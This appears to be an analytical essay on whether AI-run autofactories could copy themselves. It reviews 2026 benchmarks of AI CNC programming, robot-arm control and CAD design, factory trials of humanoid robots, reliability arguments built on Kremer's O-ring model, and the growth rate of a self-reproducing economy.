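An autofactory's designers can avoid most of this trouble by giving the AI a 3D CAD model with the tolerances attached, so it never has to interpret a drawing. The need to look at the real part and check whether it is sitting flat in the jaws is harder to avoid.

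### Writing the program

AI does much better when it has a CAD model to work from. *MillBill* (2026), a November paper by researchers in Russia, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 100 parts from a public library. For each part, the models had to write a complete program for a three-axis mill. They could write and run their own software to work out the tool's movements, with a budget of $2 per part. A simulator then carried out the cuts. On average, GPT-6 Astra's programs left 94.3% of a part's surface within 0.1 mm of the design, and Opus 5.5's left 83.0%.

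In the researchers' own system, also called MillBill, ordinary software recognises features such as holes and pockets, chooses which sides to cut from, calculates the tool's movements and simulates the result. A language model only revises the choice and order of operations, the tools, and settings such as speed and depth of cut. The model is Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough for a company to run on its own computers. MillBill got 97.4% of the surface right. When Qwen had to write whole programs by itself, it got only 7.9% right, less than the 10.6% that an uncut block of metal would have scored.

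The language model contributed little to MillBill's success. Without it, the software reached 97.0% by following standard shop practice. Adding the model improved 43 of the 100 parts and made 23 worse. These results support Feynman's decision to leave the Autofac's tool movements to CAM software and suggest that much of the routine planning for a mill does not need a language model.

The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-6 Astra, which got no feedback on its programs, while MillBill could simulate its plan, find the errors and try again up to three times. MillBill scored 95.6% on its first attempt, so more than half of its lead came from the retries. With a stricter limit of 0.05 mm, GPT-6 Astra led by 90.2% to 89.3%.

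Much of the difficulty came from turning the part over. Ninety of the 100 parts needed cuts from more than one side, and MillBill's score fell to 66.4% when it could cut only from above. GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 made most of their mistakes when converting positions on the upright part into positions on the same part lying on its side. Each cut also starts from the metal that earlier cuts left, so a correct list of operations can still produce the wrong shape, as Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *CNCGEN*.

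The 97% score is an average over surface area, not the share of parts that were usable. One gouge in the wrong place can ruin a part whose surface is otherwise perfect. A tolerance of 0.1 mm is also much too loose for the motor shaft's bearing seat, which could vary by only 0.011 mm. In the simulator, parts never bend or vibrate, tools never wear, and fixtures never get in the way. An AI could therefore get full marks while making both of Gemini's characteristic mistakes with the brass part, which were ignoring how it would bend and drilling where the clamp was.

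Most of the evidence about commercial CAM assistants comes from the companies that sell them. Autodesk says its Fusion software can recognise holes, generate finishing cuts for a whole part, remove burrs, and produce routines that measure the part on the machine. ENCY Software released a trial version of its CAM Agent assistant in September 2026. According to the company's announcement in Laser Focus World, *ENCY 3.0 Is Here*, users can ask it in plain language to choose tools, create operations or find out what went wrong in a simulation.

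A startup called Limitless Labs makes the bolder claim that its agent can save half the work. The company reports pilot programmes with Cadillac, Blue Origin and the toolmaker Sandvik. In *Limitless Labs Raises $20 Million in Series A Funding for Agentic CAD*, a reporter for the trade site 3DPrint.com covered the claim, counted about 50 startups promising similar savings, and asked where their training data came from. All three companies describe their products as tools to help a programmer, who stays in charge.

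Halving a programmer's time would matter less for an autofactory than for a job shop. Suppose the factory has 1,000 parts and each takes four hours to program. The programming would take 4,000 hours, or about two years for one person, but every later copy of the factory could use the same programs. An assistant that halved the work would therefore save about one person-year in total, however many copies were built. It would be more valuable if engineers kept changing the design, since every changed part needs a new program.

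### Controlling a robot arm

A factory can copy a program for free, but it still has to clamp every part it makes. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, gives some evidence of how well general-purpose AI models can do that sort of physical work. It put language models in control of several robots, most of them simulated. Its test suite, Embody, includes balancing, walking and handling objects, and combines most of the results into a single score. Claude Opus 4 scored 0.115, and the much newer Claude Mythos Preview scored 0.389.

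The handling tests took place in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to do tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. When models chose every movement of the gripper themselves, Mythos Preview did best, completing 5.5% of its attempts, and many models completed none. Newer models got further before failing and were more likely to reach and touch the right object.

Berman and colleagues let the models move a small red cross around the picture from the gripper's camera to find out which object was under the cross and how far away it was. On a set of ten tasks, this raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. Depth maps, which show the distance to everything at once, hardly helped. This kind of information would be easier to provide in an autofactory than in a kitchen, because the factory's cameras can stay in fixed positions and a machine tool's controls already record the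 position of its table to within a few hundredths of a millimetre.

Slow decisions are another obstacle. Without extended reasoning, a model typically took 5 to 15 seconds to respond to one or two pictures. With a lot of reasoning, two recent Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds. The Autofac's five-week schedule allows about 13 minutes for each setup. If the movements themselves take no time, that is enough for 78 movements at 10 seconds per decision, or 13 at 60 seconds.

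Specialised models are much faster and more reliable. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a neural network trained to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot arm movements. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that computes movements up to 32 times a second on a single gaming graphics card. It succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials (97.6%) on LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks that Berman and colleagues adapted.

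Berman and colleagues had a language model supervise a VLA called MolmoAct as it moved a robot arm. On familiar tasks, MolmoAct did worse with any of the language models than it did alone. Mythos Preview lowered its performance more than two earlier Claude models did, because it overrode good movements too often. But supervision helped on three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do alone, and Mythos Preview completed a significant share of those. In a factory, this would favour leaving routine loading to the VLA and using the language model only when something unusual happens, provided the system can tell when that is.

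Success rates tend to be lower with real objects. *X-World* (2026) reports trials of four VLA-type systems on six tabletop tasks, such as stacking one block on another or putting a bowl in a drawer. The best system succeeded in 98 of 120 trials, and the well-known model π0.5 succeeded in 54. If setting up a machine took ten such steps and the best system could not correct mistakes, it would complete the setup only about 13% of the time.

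Fitting parts together, which an autofactory would have to do to assemble a whole machine shop, is harder still. *Beyond Actions* (2026) tested a new method of controlling robot hands on 11 tasks. The method succeeded in 51% of attempts overall, but only 9% of attempts at the assembly task.

More training on a single job can help, and a Siemens study gives some idea of how much work that takes. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a robot at a plant in Erlangen, Germany, that picks a transparent bag of accessories from a pile and tucks it into a cardboard package, low enough for the package to close. Siemens started with π0.5, then repeatedly collected data, retrained the model, tested it and recorded more examples of recovering from its failures. The team accumulated 2,535 recordings, which total about ten hours.

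The study's ten hours of recordings covered one packing task, and the robot still failed in recurring ways. If each of an Autofac's 1,000 parts also needed ten hours, the total would be only 10,000 hours, or five years of work for one person, and every later Autofac could use the result. But clamping a part tightly enough for cutting, without bending it, may take considerably more practice than packing a bag.

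### Robots at work in factories

Ordinary robot arms already load machine tools, including in FANUC's plants, and a fixed arm can complete a loading cycle in as little as 10 seconds. But switching to a new part may require new grippers and programming. Factories are testing humanoid robots mainly because the robots might adapt to such changes without a rebuilt production line.

The best example of loading comes from ZhaoFeng Mechanical, a Chinese maker of wheel bearings. Fifteen Kuavo humanoid robots load and unload more than ten kinds of part at 15 stations there. *New Labor Clocks In*, an industry analyst's column in City News Service, gives their success rate as above 98%. Each load takes a robot 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled worker. At first the robots could not hold the parts steadily, and they needed about 15,000 practice grasps to learn how. Oil, changing light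 and people walking past also caused problems that had not come up in the laboratory.

In a year, the robots handled over 60,000 parts in about 1,000 hours. The hours are probably a total for the whole group, because robots working 1,000 hours each would have handled only four parts an hour. As a group total, 1,000 hours means an average of 67 hours per robot, less than two ordinary working weeks.

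Two other factory tests measured both speed and success rate. In April 2026, Siemens (2026) announced that a wheeled robot from the company Humanoid had moved 60 containers an hour for more than eight hours at the Erlangen plant, with a success rate above 90%. In Nanchang, China, four Genie G2 robots made by AgiBot worked an eight-hour shift in a tablet computer factory. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, they did final quality checks on 310 units an hour, about as fast as people, and succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. They could also handle objects up to a centimetre out of position.

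To compare these robots with a machine shop that runs overnight, it helps to convert success rates into hours. On average,

time between failures = time per item ÷ share of attempts that fail

| Robots and job | Success rate | Time per item | Time between failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid's robot, moving containers | Above 90% | 60 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Kuavo, loading bearing parts | Above 98% | 35–40 seconds | About 30 minutes |
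| Four Genie G2s, checking tablets | Above 99.9% | 12 seconds for the group | About 3 hours |

The real times should be somewhat longer, since each success rate is a minimum. A failure doesn't have to stop production either, because the robot may be able to try again. But a machining cell has to average about 150 hours between stops to run through nine out of ten 16-hour nights without stopping. To reach that average, these robots would have to recover from nearly all their failures.

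The target is easier to meet when each part takes longer to cut. A robot that loads a part every 37 seconds makes about 14,500 loads in 150 hours, so it can fail only once in that many attempts. If each part takes ten minutes to cut, the robot makes only 900 loads in the same time, and a success rate of 99.9%, or one failure in 1,000 loads, is just enough. The Genie G2s reportedly reached that rate at a different job. But in a machine shop the robot would also have to replace inserts, clear chips and wipe the supports, and failures at those jobs would count too.

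In another long trial, a robot called Figure 02 spent 11 months putting sheet-metal parts in place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. It handled 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds, according to *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*, from the Czech site Centrum.cz. The trial was a good test of durability, although the robot worked for only about 16% of the hours in those 11 months. It did the same operation throughout, in an area BMW had prepared for it, while people nearby dealt with anything unusual.

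Centrum.cz reports that humanoid robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes. The carmaker Renault, which has 11,000 conventional robots, considers human dexterity irreplaceable. It still plans to have 350 humanoids in its factories by the end of 2027.

A system that Mitsubishi Electric announced on 21 October 2026 comes closest to doing the chores that CNC machines still need people for. An operator describes a job in ordinary language, and AI software divides it between a humanoid robot and a CNC machine tool. The robot's tasks include setting up and cleaning the machine, removing and inspecting finished parts, and responding to faults. But the software can only combine tasks registered beforehand, according to the Chinese technology site 天极网 in *三菱电机发布人形机器人与CNC协同系统*. Mitsubishi Electric planned to show the system at a trade fair later that month. It hopes to put the system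 into practical use by 2030 and eventually to run factories without people, according to the Japanese site ASCII.jp in *三菱電機、フィジカルAIでヒューマノイドと工作機械が連携する自動化システムを開発*.

### Robots that help build robots

UBTech and FANUC already use robots to help make more robots, though both still need people in their plants.

Mitsubishi Motors, a separate company from Mitsubishi Electric, plans to join them. In July 2026, it announced that it would build humanoids at its Kyoto plant with Highlanders, a University of Tokyo startup. News On Japan's *Mitsubishi Announces AI Robot Mass Production* reports that the first of these robots will work in Mitsubishi's own factories. This is still only a plan, but if some of the robots worked on the Kyoto line, they would help make more robots like themselves.

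Wiring will probably need people for longer than carrying will. Cables are floppy, and a worker has to thread them through tight spaces and push each connector fully into place. The analyst in City News Service expects it to take at least another eight years before humanoids in car factories can assemble wiring, weld, paint or polish. Such a long forecast is uncertain, because the best Embody score has more than tripled within a few generations of models. But a humanoid robot has dozens of motors and sensors to connect, so building one will need people for as long as wiring does.

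A plant could add many more robots for carrying and loading without changing this. Suppose a robot takes 20 hours of human labour to assemble, five of them for wiring. If machines took over everything else, the same workforce could build four times as many robots. After that, output could grow only as fast as the number of people doing the wiring.

### From a plan to a finished part

None of the planning tests involved cutting metal. Karvonen wrote a model plan for the brass part but expected that getting the process to work would probably take some trial and error. Even if a plan specifies the right tool, speed and clamp, the first part can come out tapered because the bar bent more than expected. Someone then has to measure the taper, work out the cause and change the plan, and a test that scores only the written plan cannot measure the ability to do this.

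The factory robots did not have to plan, because people had decided in advance where the sheet metal went at BMW and how to present the parts at ZhaoFeng. An Autofac's robot would face a new part every hour or so, often using a fixture it had just made. A year of loading the same bearing rings can show which of a robot's joints wear out, but not how well the robot would handle a thousand different parts.

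Connecting good planning to good handling may also be difficult in itself. Even with an AI that could pass a much harder version of the lathe test, Andy expected many unforeseen problems in getting it to work with the other parts of a mostly automated machine shop, such as software to translate its plans and a large stock of tools and metal that loaded itself. Similar problems left the driverless carts at anithite's company idle for a decade.

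## Why engineering is harder than trial and error

The driverless carts at anithite's company could drive. Nobody managed to design a shop in which driving was any use, and anithite thinks automation usually fails for reasons of this kind. In the comments on *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, the engineer turned that experience into an argument about autofactories, which runs roughly as follows:

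1. A system that could make almost any metal part would be worth a lot of money, but it still could not make a copy of itself.
2. A copy also needs wire, plastics, lubricants, electronics and refined metal. People keep the processes that make these things running today, so someone would have to redesign much of industry to run without them.
3. Redesigning it takes sound engineering. Trial and error won't do, because people who tinker with a process often make it less reliable.
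4. Good engineers are too scarce to do all this work.
5. AI that can do engineering is therefore what would make a self-copying factory possible.

"Engineering AI" here means AI that can design reliable machines and processes and find the cause when they fail. Feynman's plan requires only AI that can do a machinist's job in a factory that people have already designed.

### How much there is to design

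Few people dispute the claim about metal parts, and Feynman never expected an Autofac to make its own electronics. The size of the design job is much less certain.

anithite estimates that the metal-parts system alone would take 100 to 1,000 years of work by engineers in the top 1% of ability. They would produce an enormous shared collection of files, with designs for machine tools, robots and electronics, the software to run them, better CAM, and AI for the awkward handling jobs. At $300,000 per engineer per year, this would cost $30 million to $300 million, which is little next to the $100 billion or more for a billion starter packs. If the system has 1,000 different parts, the estimate allows 200 to 2,000 hours for each. Programming the cuts might take four. Most of the time must therefore go on deciding what the parts should be and finding out why they don't work together. anithite gives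 no breakdown, so all of this is very rough.

Nobody has made a comparable estimate for the rest of the loop. In the discussion under anithite's *The economy is a graph not a pipeline* (2026), the engineer guesses that a million engineers of similar ability could achieve full automation. In one year, they would do 1,000 times as much work as the upper estimate for the metal parts.

A commenter there doubted that a smaller, self-contained industry could exist. The commenter argued that nearly everything is within three steps of steel, concrete or copper wire, so a group of factories that wanted to do without the rest of the economy would have to match the economy of a large country. anithite agreed that the list of processes is very long, but pointed out that most manufacturing today serves consumers, so an industrial core could make only machine tools, wire, sheet metal, motors and other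 machinery. This reply works better for products than for processes, because a factory that gives up making toasters still needs every step in making insulated wire.

Good design can shorten the list. An Autofac needs an imported controller for every motor, and anithite would replace most of the large motors with hydraulics. One big pump would supply high-pressure oil to many machines, much as workshops now share compressed air, and a small motor at each joint would only work a valve. At 200 times atmospheric pressure, a piston with an area of 2 cm² pushes with about 4,000 newtons, four times the force of the roughing cut described earlier. Oil pumped into the narrow gap between two moving surfaces can also serve as a bearing, which avoids the need to grind hardened steel balls. The machines would waste more energy, and hydraulic valves need very close fits, but the factory would need far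 fewer power electronics. anithite's example is Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, though the company replaced the hydraulic version with an electric one in 2024.

Design can also remove jobs that robots do badly. Two robots at anithite's company developed cable damage because someone had routed the cables so that they flexed too much. A robot that moves every ten seconds bends its cables about three million times a year, so a cable good for a million bends would last less than four months. Cables also need people to install them, so electric car makers use rigid metal bars, which a machine can stack and bolt, for many high-voltage connections. Refrigerator makers avoid handling floppy sheets of foam by producing the foam inside the refrigerator wall.

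A commenter replied that better robots could change many of these design rules, and that robots could learn in simulation to handle floppy things if the physics models were good enough. Either way, before a thousand copies of a robot are built, someone has to notice that one of its cables will break.

### One bad step in a thousand

In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch because cold had stiffened the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after these seals in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), and anithite uses the model to explain why full automation keeps failing.

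In Kremer's model, making a product takes n tasks, and one badly done task can ruin the whole. Each worker has a quality q, the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker ruins one product in twenty, or that every product comes out slightly flawed and sells for 5% less. Expected output is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × n × B

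where k is capital, α (between 0 and 1) measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker, with one unit of capital, when nobody makes mistakes.

Because the qualities multiply, a firm can't replace one good worker with two mediocre ones. If ten workers each do one task on a product, raising one worker's q from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 8.2% of the product's full value when the other nine have a q of 0.99, but only 3.5% when they have a q of 0.90. Firms full of good workers therefore pay more for another good worker, and skilled people end up working together. Kremer used this to explain how modest differences in skill could produce very large differences in wages and output between countries.

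anithite applies the idea to the people who automate factories. If hundreds of details must all be right, a team that gets most of them right still has a cell that stops every few hours. On this view, progress would look slow for a long time and then become fast once competence passed some level. anithite guesses that automation would rapidly start to work if the median IQ rose by two standard deviations, a claim nobody can test.

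The multiplication is easy to check for a process. If it has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, then

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of runs have no failure. With steps that succeed 99.99% of the time, the figure is 90%.

Real factories manage with worse steps than this because they inspect their work. Suppose a step fails with probability f, an immediate inspection catches a share c of the failures, and the factory redoes the step until it passes. The probability that a bad result gets through is

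f × (1 − c) / (1 − f × c) ≈ f × (1 − c)

With f = 0.1% and c = 90%, about one step in 10,000 leaves a fault behind. The chance of a good product after 1,000 steps therefore rises from 37% to 90%. Redoing the failed steps adds less than a tenth of a percent to the work, though the inspections also take time.

Machining benefits less than this, because metal can't be put back once it is removed. A shaft that comes out too thin has to be scrapped, and all the earlier work on it is lost. In a related result, Kremer concluded that firms should put their best workers on the last tasks in a sequence, because a mistake there destroys the most value.

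Inspection also must not fail for the same reasons as the process. In the earlier example, a speck of dirt caused a false measurement, which led to scrap that would not have occurred without inspection. *Challenger*'s joint had a second O-ring as a backup, but the same cold stiffened both. So the simple multiplication is too pessimistic for a factory that inspects well, but an engineer has to work out where to inspect and what could make the inspection wrong.

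### Why tinkering can make a process worse

Suppose a process works 99.99% of the time. A good change might raise that to 99.995%, anithite writes, while a bad one might lower it to 99.9%. In a chain of 1,000 such steps, making the good change at every step raises the share of faultless runs from 90% to 95%, while making the bad one lowers it to 37%.

Someone watching the process can't see the good change. To tell one failure in 10,000 from one in 20,000 with fair confidence, an engineer needs about 240,000 runs before the change and as many after it, with about 24 failures expected in the first set and 12 in the second. At one run every ten minutes, each set takes four and a half years. The bad change shows up sooner, but 5,000 runs, which take five weeks, produce only about five failures, compared with an average of half a failure in the same number of runs before the change.

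A process could therefore decay without anyone being careless. Engineers keep changing things, and most changes have no visible effect. The harmful ones accumulate until failures become too frequent to miss. anithite compares this to a build-up of genetic mutations. Someone then reverses only the latest change, which leaves the process working just well enough that nobody notices a problem, with no margin for the next one. anithite considers this normal in manufacturing, outside a few industries.

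Adjusting a process too often does harm as well, and the statistician W. Edwards Deming made a teaching demonstration of it. Suppose a lathe is set correctly, but its parts vary at random with a standard deviation of σ. An operator measures each part and moves the tool to cancel the whole error. The next part then has its own random error plus the opposite of the last one, so the standard deviation rises to

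√(σ² + σ²) ≈ 1.41σ

The motor shaft's bearing seat has a total tolerance of 0.011 mm. Suppose σ is 0.002 mm. Then 0.6% of the seats are out of tolerance if the operator leaves the lathe alone, compared with about 5% with the constant corrections.

Small experiments by ordinary people can still work. Toyota's factories have improved for decades through small changes that line workers suggest. But Toyota writes down the standard way of doing each job, compares each change with that standard, and goes back if the change doesn't help. The toolmakers who first made machining precise also worked largely by trial, and they could tell at once if a surface was bad. So anithite's claim holds best for rare failures in processes that nobody measures carefully.

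Staff turnover adds to the difficulty. The user anithite complains that the person who built a system has often left, and that nobody else knows how it works. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang divides technology into tools, instructions and process knowledge, and says that an experienced workforce holds the process knowledge. If Wang is right, an autofactory's designers could not simply download the knowledge they need, because experienced workers never wrote much of it down.

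### Solving each problem once

Feynman answers that Autofacs can share what they learn. He calls a problem "tough" if the AI has to ask a person about it. The model then gets the person's solution through more training or in its instructions, so ideally a person has to solve each tough problem only once.

Let N be the number of Autofacs and h the number of calls for help that each makes per week. If the available people can answer S calls a week, the scheme needs N × h ≤ S. The Autofacs double every five weeks, so after t weeks

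h ≤ (S / N₀) × 2^(−t/5)

The number of calls for help from each Autofac must therefore halve at least every five weeks for as long as growth continues. Training more helpers barely changes this. If the number of helpers doubled in a year while the number of Autofacs doubled ten times, calls per Autofac would still have to fall by a factor of 512, rather than 1,024.

Whether sharing can achieve that depends on how many different problems there are, and Feynman asked anithite for a feeling about exactly this. Suppose that after the Autofacs have run for a total of M machine-weeks, they have met D different tough problems, and that D grows as M^β. The total running time doubles whenever the number of machines does, so the number of new problems per week grows as

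dD/dt ∝ N^β

If β is 1, every call is about a new problem and sharing achieves nothing. If β is 0.5, a thousandfold increase in Autofacs brings 32 times as many new problems a week, and a billionfold increase more than 30,000 times as many. Sharing helps enormously in that case, but the helpers are still overwhelmed. The scheme is safe only if the problems run out, or if each doubling of the running time reveals no more new problems than the previous doubling did.

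There is no data on this for machine shops. For comparison, the number of different words in a body of English text grows very roughly as the square root of its length, so rare words keep turning up. Autofacs ought to do better, since they are identical and always make the same parts. But every design change, new supplier and new site adds problems that no earlier machine has had. A shared fix that cures one fault and causes another would also reach a thousand Autofacs overnight unless the developers tried it on a few first.

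A commenter raised a related doubt about the alternative of putting humanoid robots into existing factories. The robots wouldn't replace the people who debug processes, and few people can do that work. Building factories that replicate without people might then mean designing them so that faults don't occur, or using crude remedies such as demolishing and recycling a whole factory when it wears out.

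Crude remedies can be workable when copying is fast. If one Autofac in five ran into an unsolved problem in each five-week round, and the others melted it down, numbers would grow by a factor of 1.6 per round instead of 2. After ten rounds there would be 110 Autofacs instead of 1,024, which is a heavy loss but still very fast growth. However, melting down and replacing machines only works for problems that affect some of them and not others, because a replacement would have the same design faults.

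If an AI can answer the calls, the number of copies can grow with the number of Autofacs, so S is no longer fixed. Running those copies requires computing power. So either hard problems become rare quickly enough, as Feynman hopes, or the factory needs something close to the engineering AI that anithite describes.

### What physical trials can teach

AI has improved quickly at programming partly because a computer can try a program, check the result and try again, millions of times. Karvonen doubts that this will work as well for physical jobs.

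First, mistakes cost more. As a beginner, Karvonen caused thousands of dollars of damage, which is not unusual, and tens of thousands in lost revenue by working slowly. A single mistake can cost hundreds of thousands. If an AI needed a million practice setups of 13 minutes each, and one in a thousand ended in a $5,000 crash, the crashes would cost $5 million and the practice would take one machine about 25 years. A thousand Autofacs could do the same practice in nine days, but the first few have to work before there can be a thousand.

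The result of a trial may also take years to appear. Karvonen's example is badly applied waterproofing, which causes rot long afterwards. A machined part can have a flaw that only slightly raises its chance of failing in later years. An AI that learns from rewards can't learn much from a job if nobody can yet say how well it went.

Exponential growth makes faults that take longer to appear more dangerous. If a bearing fails after 25 weeks, there are already 32 Autofacs, and the other 31 contain the same bearing. If the fault takes a year to appear, there are about a thousand Autofacs. Feynman's short-lived machines are less vulnerable to this. An Autofac that makes seven copies and then wears out needs to last only 35 weeks, so a flaw that takes three years to appear doesn't affect it, though the same flaw would be a serious problem in a windmill or a steel mill.

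Simulation can replace some of these trials. According to Karvonen, CAM software can accurately simulate most of what a CNC machine does. Such a simulation would catch many collisions before the tool moved. A simulator can also run thousands of attempts in parallel and record exactly what happened in each. But many manufacturing processes have no good simulation. Even in machining, it is much easier to calculate where the cutter goes than how a chip will tangle, where a burr will fold over, or how a dirty part will sit in the jaws. Some of the evidence is also hard to record. For example, a fingertip can feel a 0.025 mm step that wouldn't show up on video.

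Karvonen is unsure how long the difficulty will last. If AI automates AI research, it may find methods that learn from far fewer examples or produce much better simulated data. Those methods would speed up practice on a lathe, but testing whether a part lasts two years may still take two years.

### Learning from data instead

A factory that can't run many deliberate experiments still generates data all day through ordinary production, but most factories discard it. In a 2026 reply under *The economy is a graph not a pipeline*, anithite suggested that collecting this data properly, with the AI available at the time, might be enough to make automation reliable.

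This is a notable change, because in 2024 the same engineer, anithite, whose public profile lists a degree in mechatronics, thought that the loop would have to wait for engineering AI. But it is a change of emphasis by one person, so it doesn't add a second source. Elsewhere in the 2026 discussion, anithite still says that full automation depends on a narrow, engineering-heavy form of AGI and that language models can't design anything mechanical, but also that the best ones are probably better than the median engineer overall. These remarks are consistent only if fixing existing processes is a large part of the job and designing new ones can wait.

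Chipmaking is the model for this approach. A modern chip takes about 1,000 steps to make, so given the multiplication described above, chipmakers have little choice but to work this way. According to anithite, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC gathers gigabytes of data from each machine, tunes the settings automatically and uses statistical models to find which conditions go with good results.

One common technique avoids the overcorrection that Deming demonstrated. The controller cancels only a fraction λ of each measured error, and the standard deviation then becomes

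σ × √(2 / (2 − λ))

With λ = 1, this gives 1.41σ, the same as for the operator who corrects everything. With λ = 0.2, it gives only 1.05σ, and about 0.9% of the bearing seats are out of tolerance instead of 5%. The controller still adjusts for slow changes such as tool wear, but takes several parts to do so instead of one.

Pooling results from identical machines helps even more. The comparison that took four and a half years on one machine takes 40 hours on a thousand, so a colony of Autofacs could find out which changes help and which lose a nine of reliability. An ordinary job shop could not do this, because it has only a few dissimilar machines and makes a different part every day.

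Current coding agents, AI programs that write and test software, can already do much of the surrounding work. anithite thinks one could have fixed, in a single attempt, the pallet-loading code that locked up whole cells. Projects that used to take an engineer's time, such as recording data from a machine or watching it for early signs of failure, have become trivial. Some vendors already have monitoring boxes connected to manufacturing cells, and anithite expects them to start offering such services.

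Trial and error is riskier with machines than with software, which is unusually easy to undo. anithite suggests that an AI could safely repair a company's computers if it could always restore an earlier copy of the disk, but a broken spindle cannot be restored that way. Trial and error also needs engineers. TSMC, Intel and Samsung each invest more than $10 billion a year, as Wang notes, and they rely on experienced staff to interpret their measurements. Data can show that failures rise when the coolant is warm, but someone still has to think of a better way to cool it, and data from a lathe will not produce the design of a wire-drawing plant.

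### AI as a designer

Tests of mechanical design by AI are recent, and most measure whether a model can draw a part that someone else has designed. *BenchCAD* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 17,900 short programs that each build a 3D part, covering 106 families of parts such as gears, springs and twist drills. It tests whether AI models can write such a program from pictures of a part, change an existing program, and answer questions about a part from its pictures or code.

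Measuring success is harder than it looks. A usual score is the volume that two shapes share, divided by the volume that either one fills. Take a steel plate 100 mm square and 20 mm thick with four 8 mm bolt holes. A model that leaves out all four holes still scores 98%, and nobody can bolt the plate to anything. For editing tasks, Zhang and colleagues therefore counted how much of the remaining difference a model removed:

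score = (overlap after the edit − overlap before) / (1 − overlap before)

A model that changes nothing scores zero. If the original overlaps the target by 95% and the edited version by 97%, the score is 40%.

The models usually got the rough outline right but the engineering wrong. They often replaced a twisted or curved shape with a flat outline pushed straight through the material. In *BenchCAD*, a blog post about the benchmark, Zhang lists other missing details, including screw threads and the rounded edges that engineers call fillets. The models could make simple edits, such as changing one number, but were bad at combining several changes. Zhang considers this the more serious weakness, because engineers mostly modify existing designs. Extra training on one family of parts also helped surprisingly little with others, which is discouraging for a factory that needs a thousand different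 parts. But the study dates from May 2026, and newer models have replaced the ones it tested.

AI systems did better in a more recent test, *Parametric CAD Bench v3* (Chen, Xia and Mao, 2026), which gave 13 of them 100 tasks in FreeCAD, a free CAD program. The systems could run the program themselves and had to submit an editable model. By late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working through the company's coding agent, had the highest average score, 61%. It averaged 85% on the 40 tasks that supplied an engineering drawing, which implies about 45% on the 60 that supplied a written description.

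The systems did worse with written descriptions than with drawings, which is odd because models have read drawings badly in other tests. The scoring may partly explain this. One written task, a plate full of triangular openings, included 86 dimensions, and a system earned credit for a dimension only if the checking software could find it in the finished model. The test also gives no marks for volume if the volume is wrong by 1% or more. The scores count partial marks, so 85% does not mean that 85% of the parts were right. Chen and colleagues add that passing their checks doesn't show that anyone could manufacture the part.

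A whole machine is harder for AI than a single part. CADCLAW's *How well can AI assemble a machine?* describes a test of three AI systems on the frame of a large 3D printer, which is about two metres long and has roughly 100 parts. Each system received the CAD file for every part, one picture of the finished machine and a few design constraints, but no assembly instructions. Two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with different CAD software, and the third used OpenAI's Codex.

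Each system took between 13 and 49 minutes to include every part and connect it to something, but nobody could have built any of the three machines. Beams that should have met end to end occupied the same space, and all three systems turned the vertical posts the wrong way. A typical part was nearly 50 mm out of place relative to its neighbours. The systems correctly oriented between 47% and 69% of the parts that can go in the wrong way round. The company behind the test also supplied the machine and the grading software, and it ran each system only once, so the ranking of the three is less informative than the mistakes they shared.

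These tests also leave out most of what anithite means by engineering. The systems didn't have to choose between hydraulic and electric joints, or notice that a cable would break after four months. Chen and colleagues mention a small 2026 test, CAD-bench, that comes closer. It simulates whether gears turn together and checks whether threaded parts match, but it doesn't cover wear, dirt or the cost of making the parts. The claim that AI can't design anything mechanical already looks too strong for single parts, but there is hardly any evidence either way for machines that must run for months without people.

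Engineers also have to choose their experiments well. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI models on that skill with eight open-ended problems. The models decided which experiments to run and what to conclude, while a separate AI did the programming. The standard for each problem was the best attempt by a human expert from a group of 24. A model that reaches the expert's score with half as much computing for experiments counts as twice as good at choosing them.

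All eight problems were in AI research, where an experiment produces a score, breaks nothing, and can run again from the same starting point. The same skill would be more useful in a factory, because each trial there takes more time and material. An engineer who needs ten test bearings instead of twenty uses half the bearings and half the machine time. But if a bearing has to last 35 weeks, the first full test still takes 35 weeks, or seven doublings, unless the engineer can wear it out faster without changing how it fails.

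## How fast a self-reproducing economy could double

The world economy already makes its own wire-drawing plants and chip factories, so it doesn't need starter packs. The one input it can't manufacture is human labor. If AI and robots could do all of that labor, the economy as a whole would be an autofactory. Its doubling time would depend on how long its machines and buildings take to produce an equal amount of new machines and buildings.

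Most calculations of the doubling time give a year or two, assuming that other technology stays as it is. Feynman's figure of five weeks is much shorter, largely because he assumes smaller machines.

### An economy with one good

A simple model economy makes a single good, which serves as both raw material and machinery. Each dollar of yearly output uses up $0.50 of the good and requires another $0.70 of it as capital, the lasting stock of machines and buildings. Capital wears out at 10% a year. Robots do the work for free, and nobody consumes anything.

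Out of each dollar, $0.50 goes on inputs and $0.07 replaces worn-out capital. The other $0.43 becomes new capital, on top of the existing $0.70, so the growth rate is

g = (0.50 − 0.07) / 0.70 = 0.5/0.7 − 0.1 ≈ 0.61 a year

and the doubling time is 0.69/0.61, or about 1.1 years. This is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician who designed the self-copying automaton also worked out how to find this rate for an economy with many goods.

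The growth rate depends mostly on how much capital each dollar of output requires. If the machines ran twice as many hours a week, each dollar of output would require only $0.35 of capital, and growth would rise to 1.33 a year. Making the capital last twice as long would raise growth only to 0.66.

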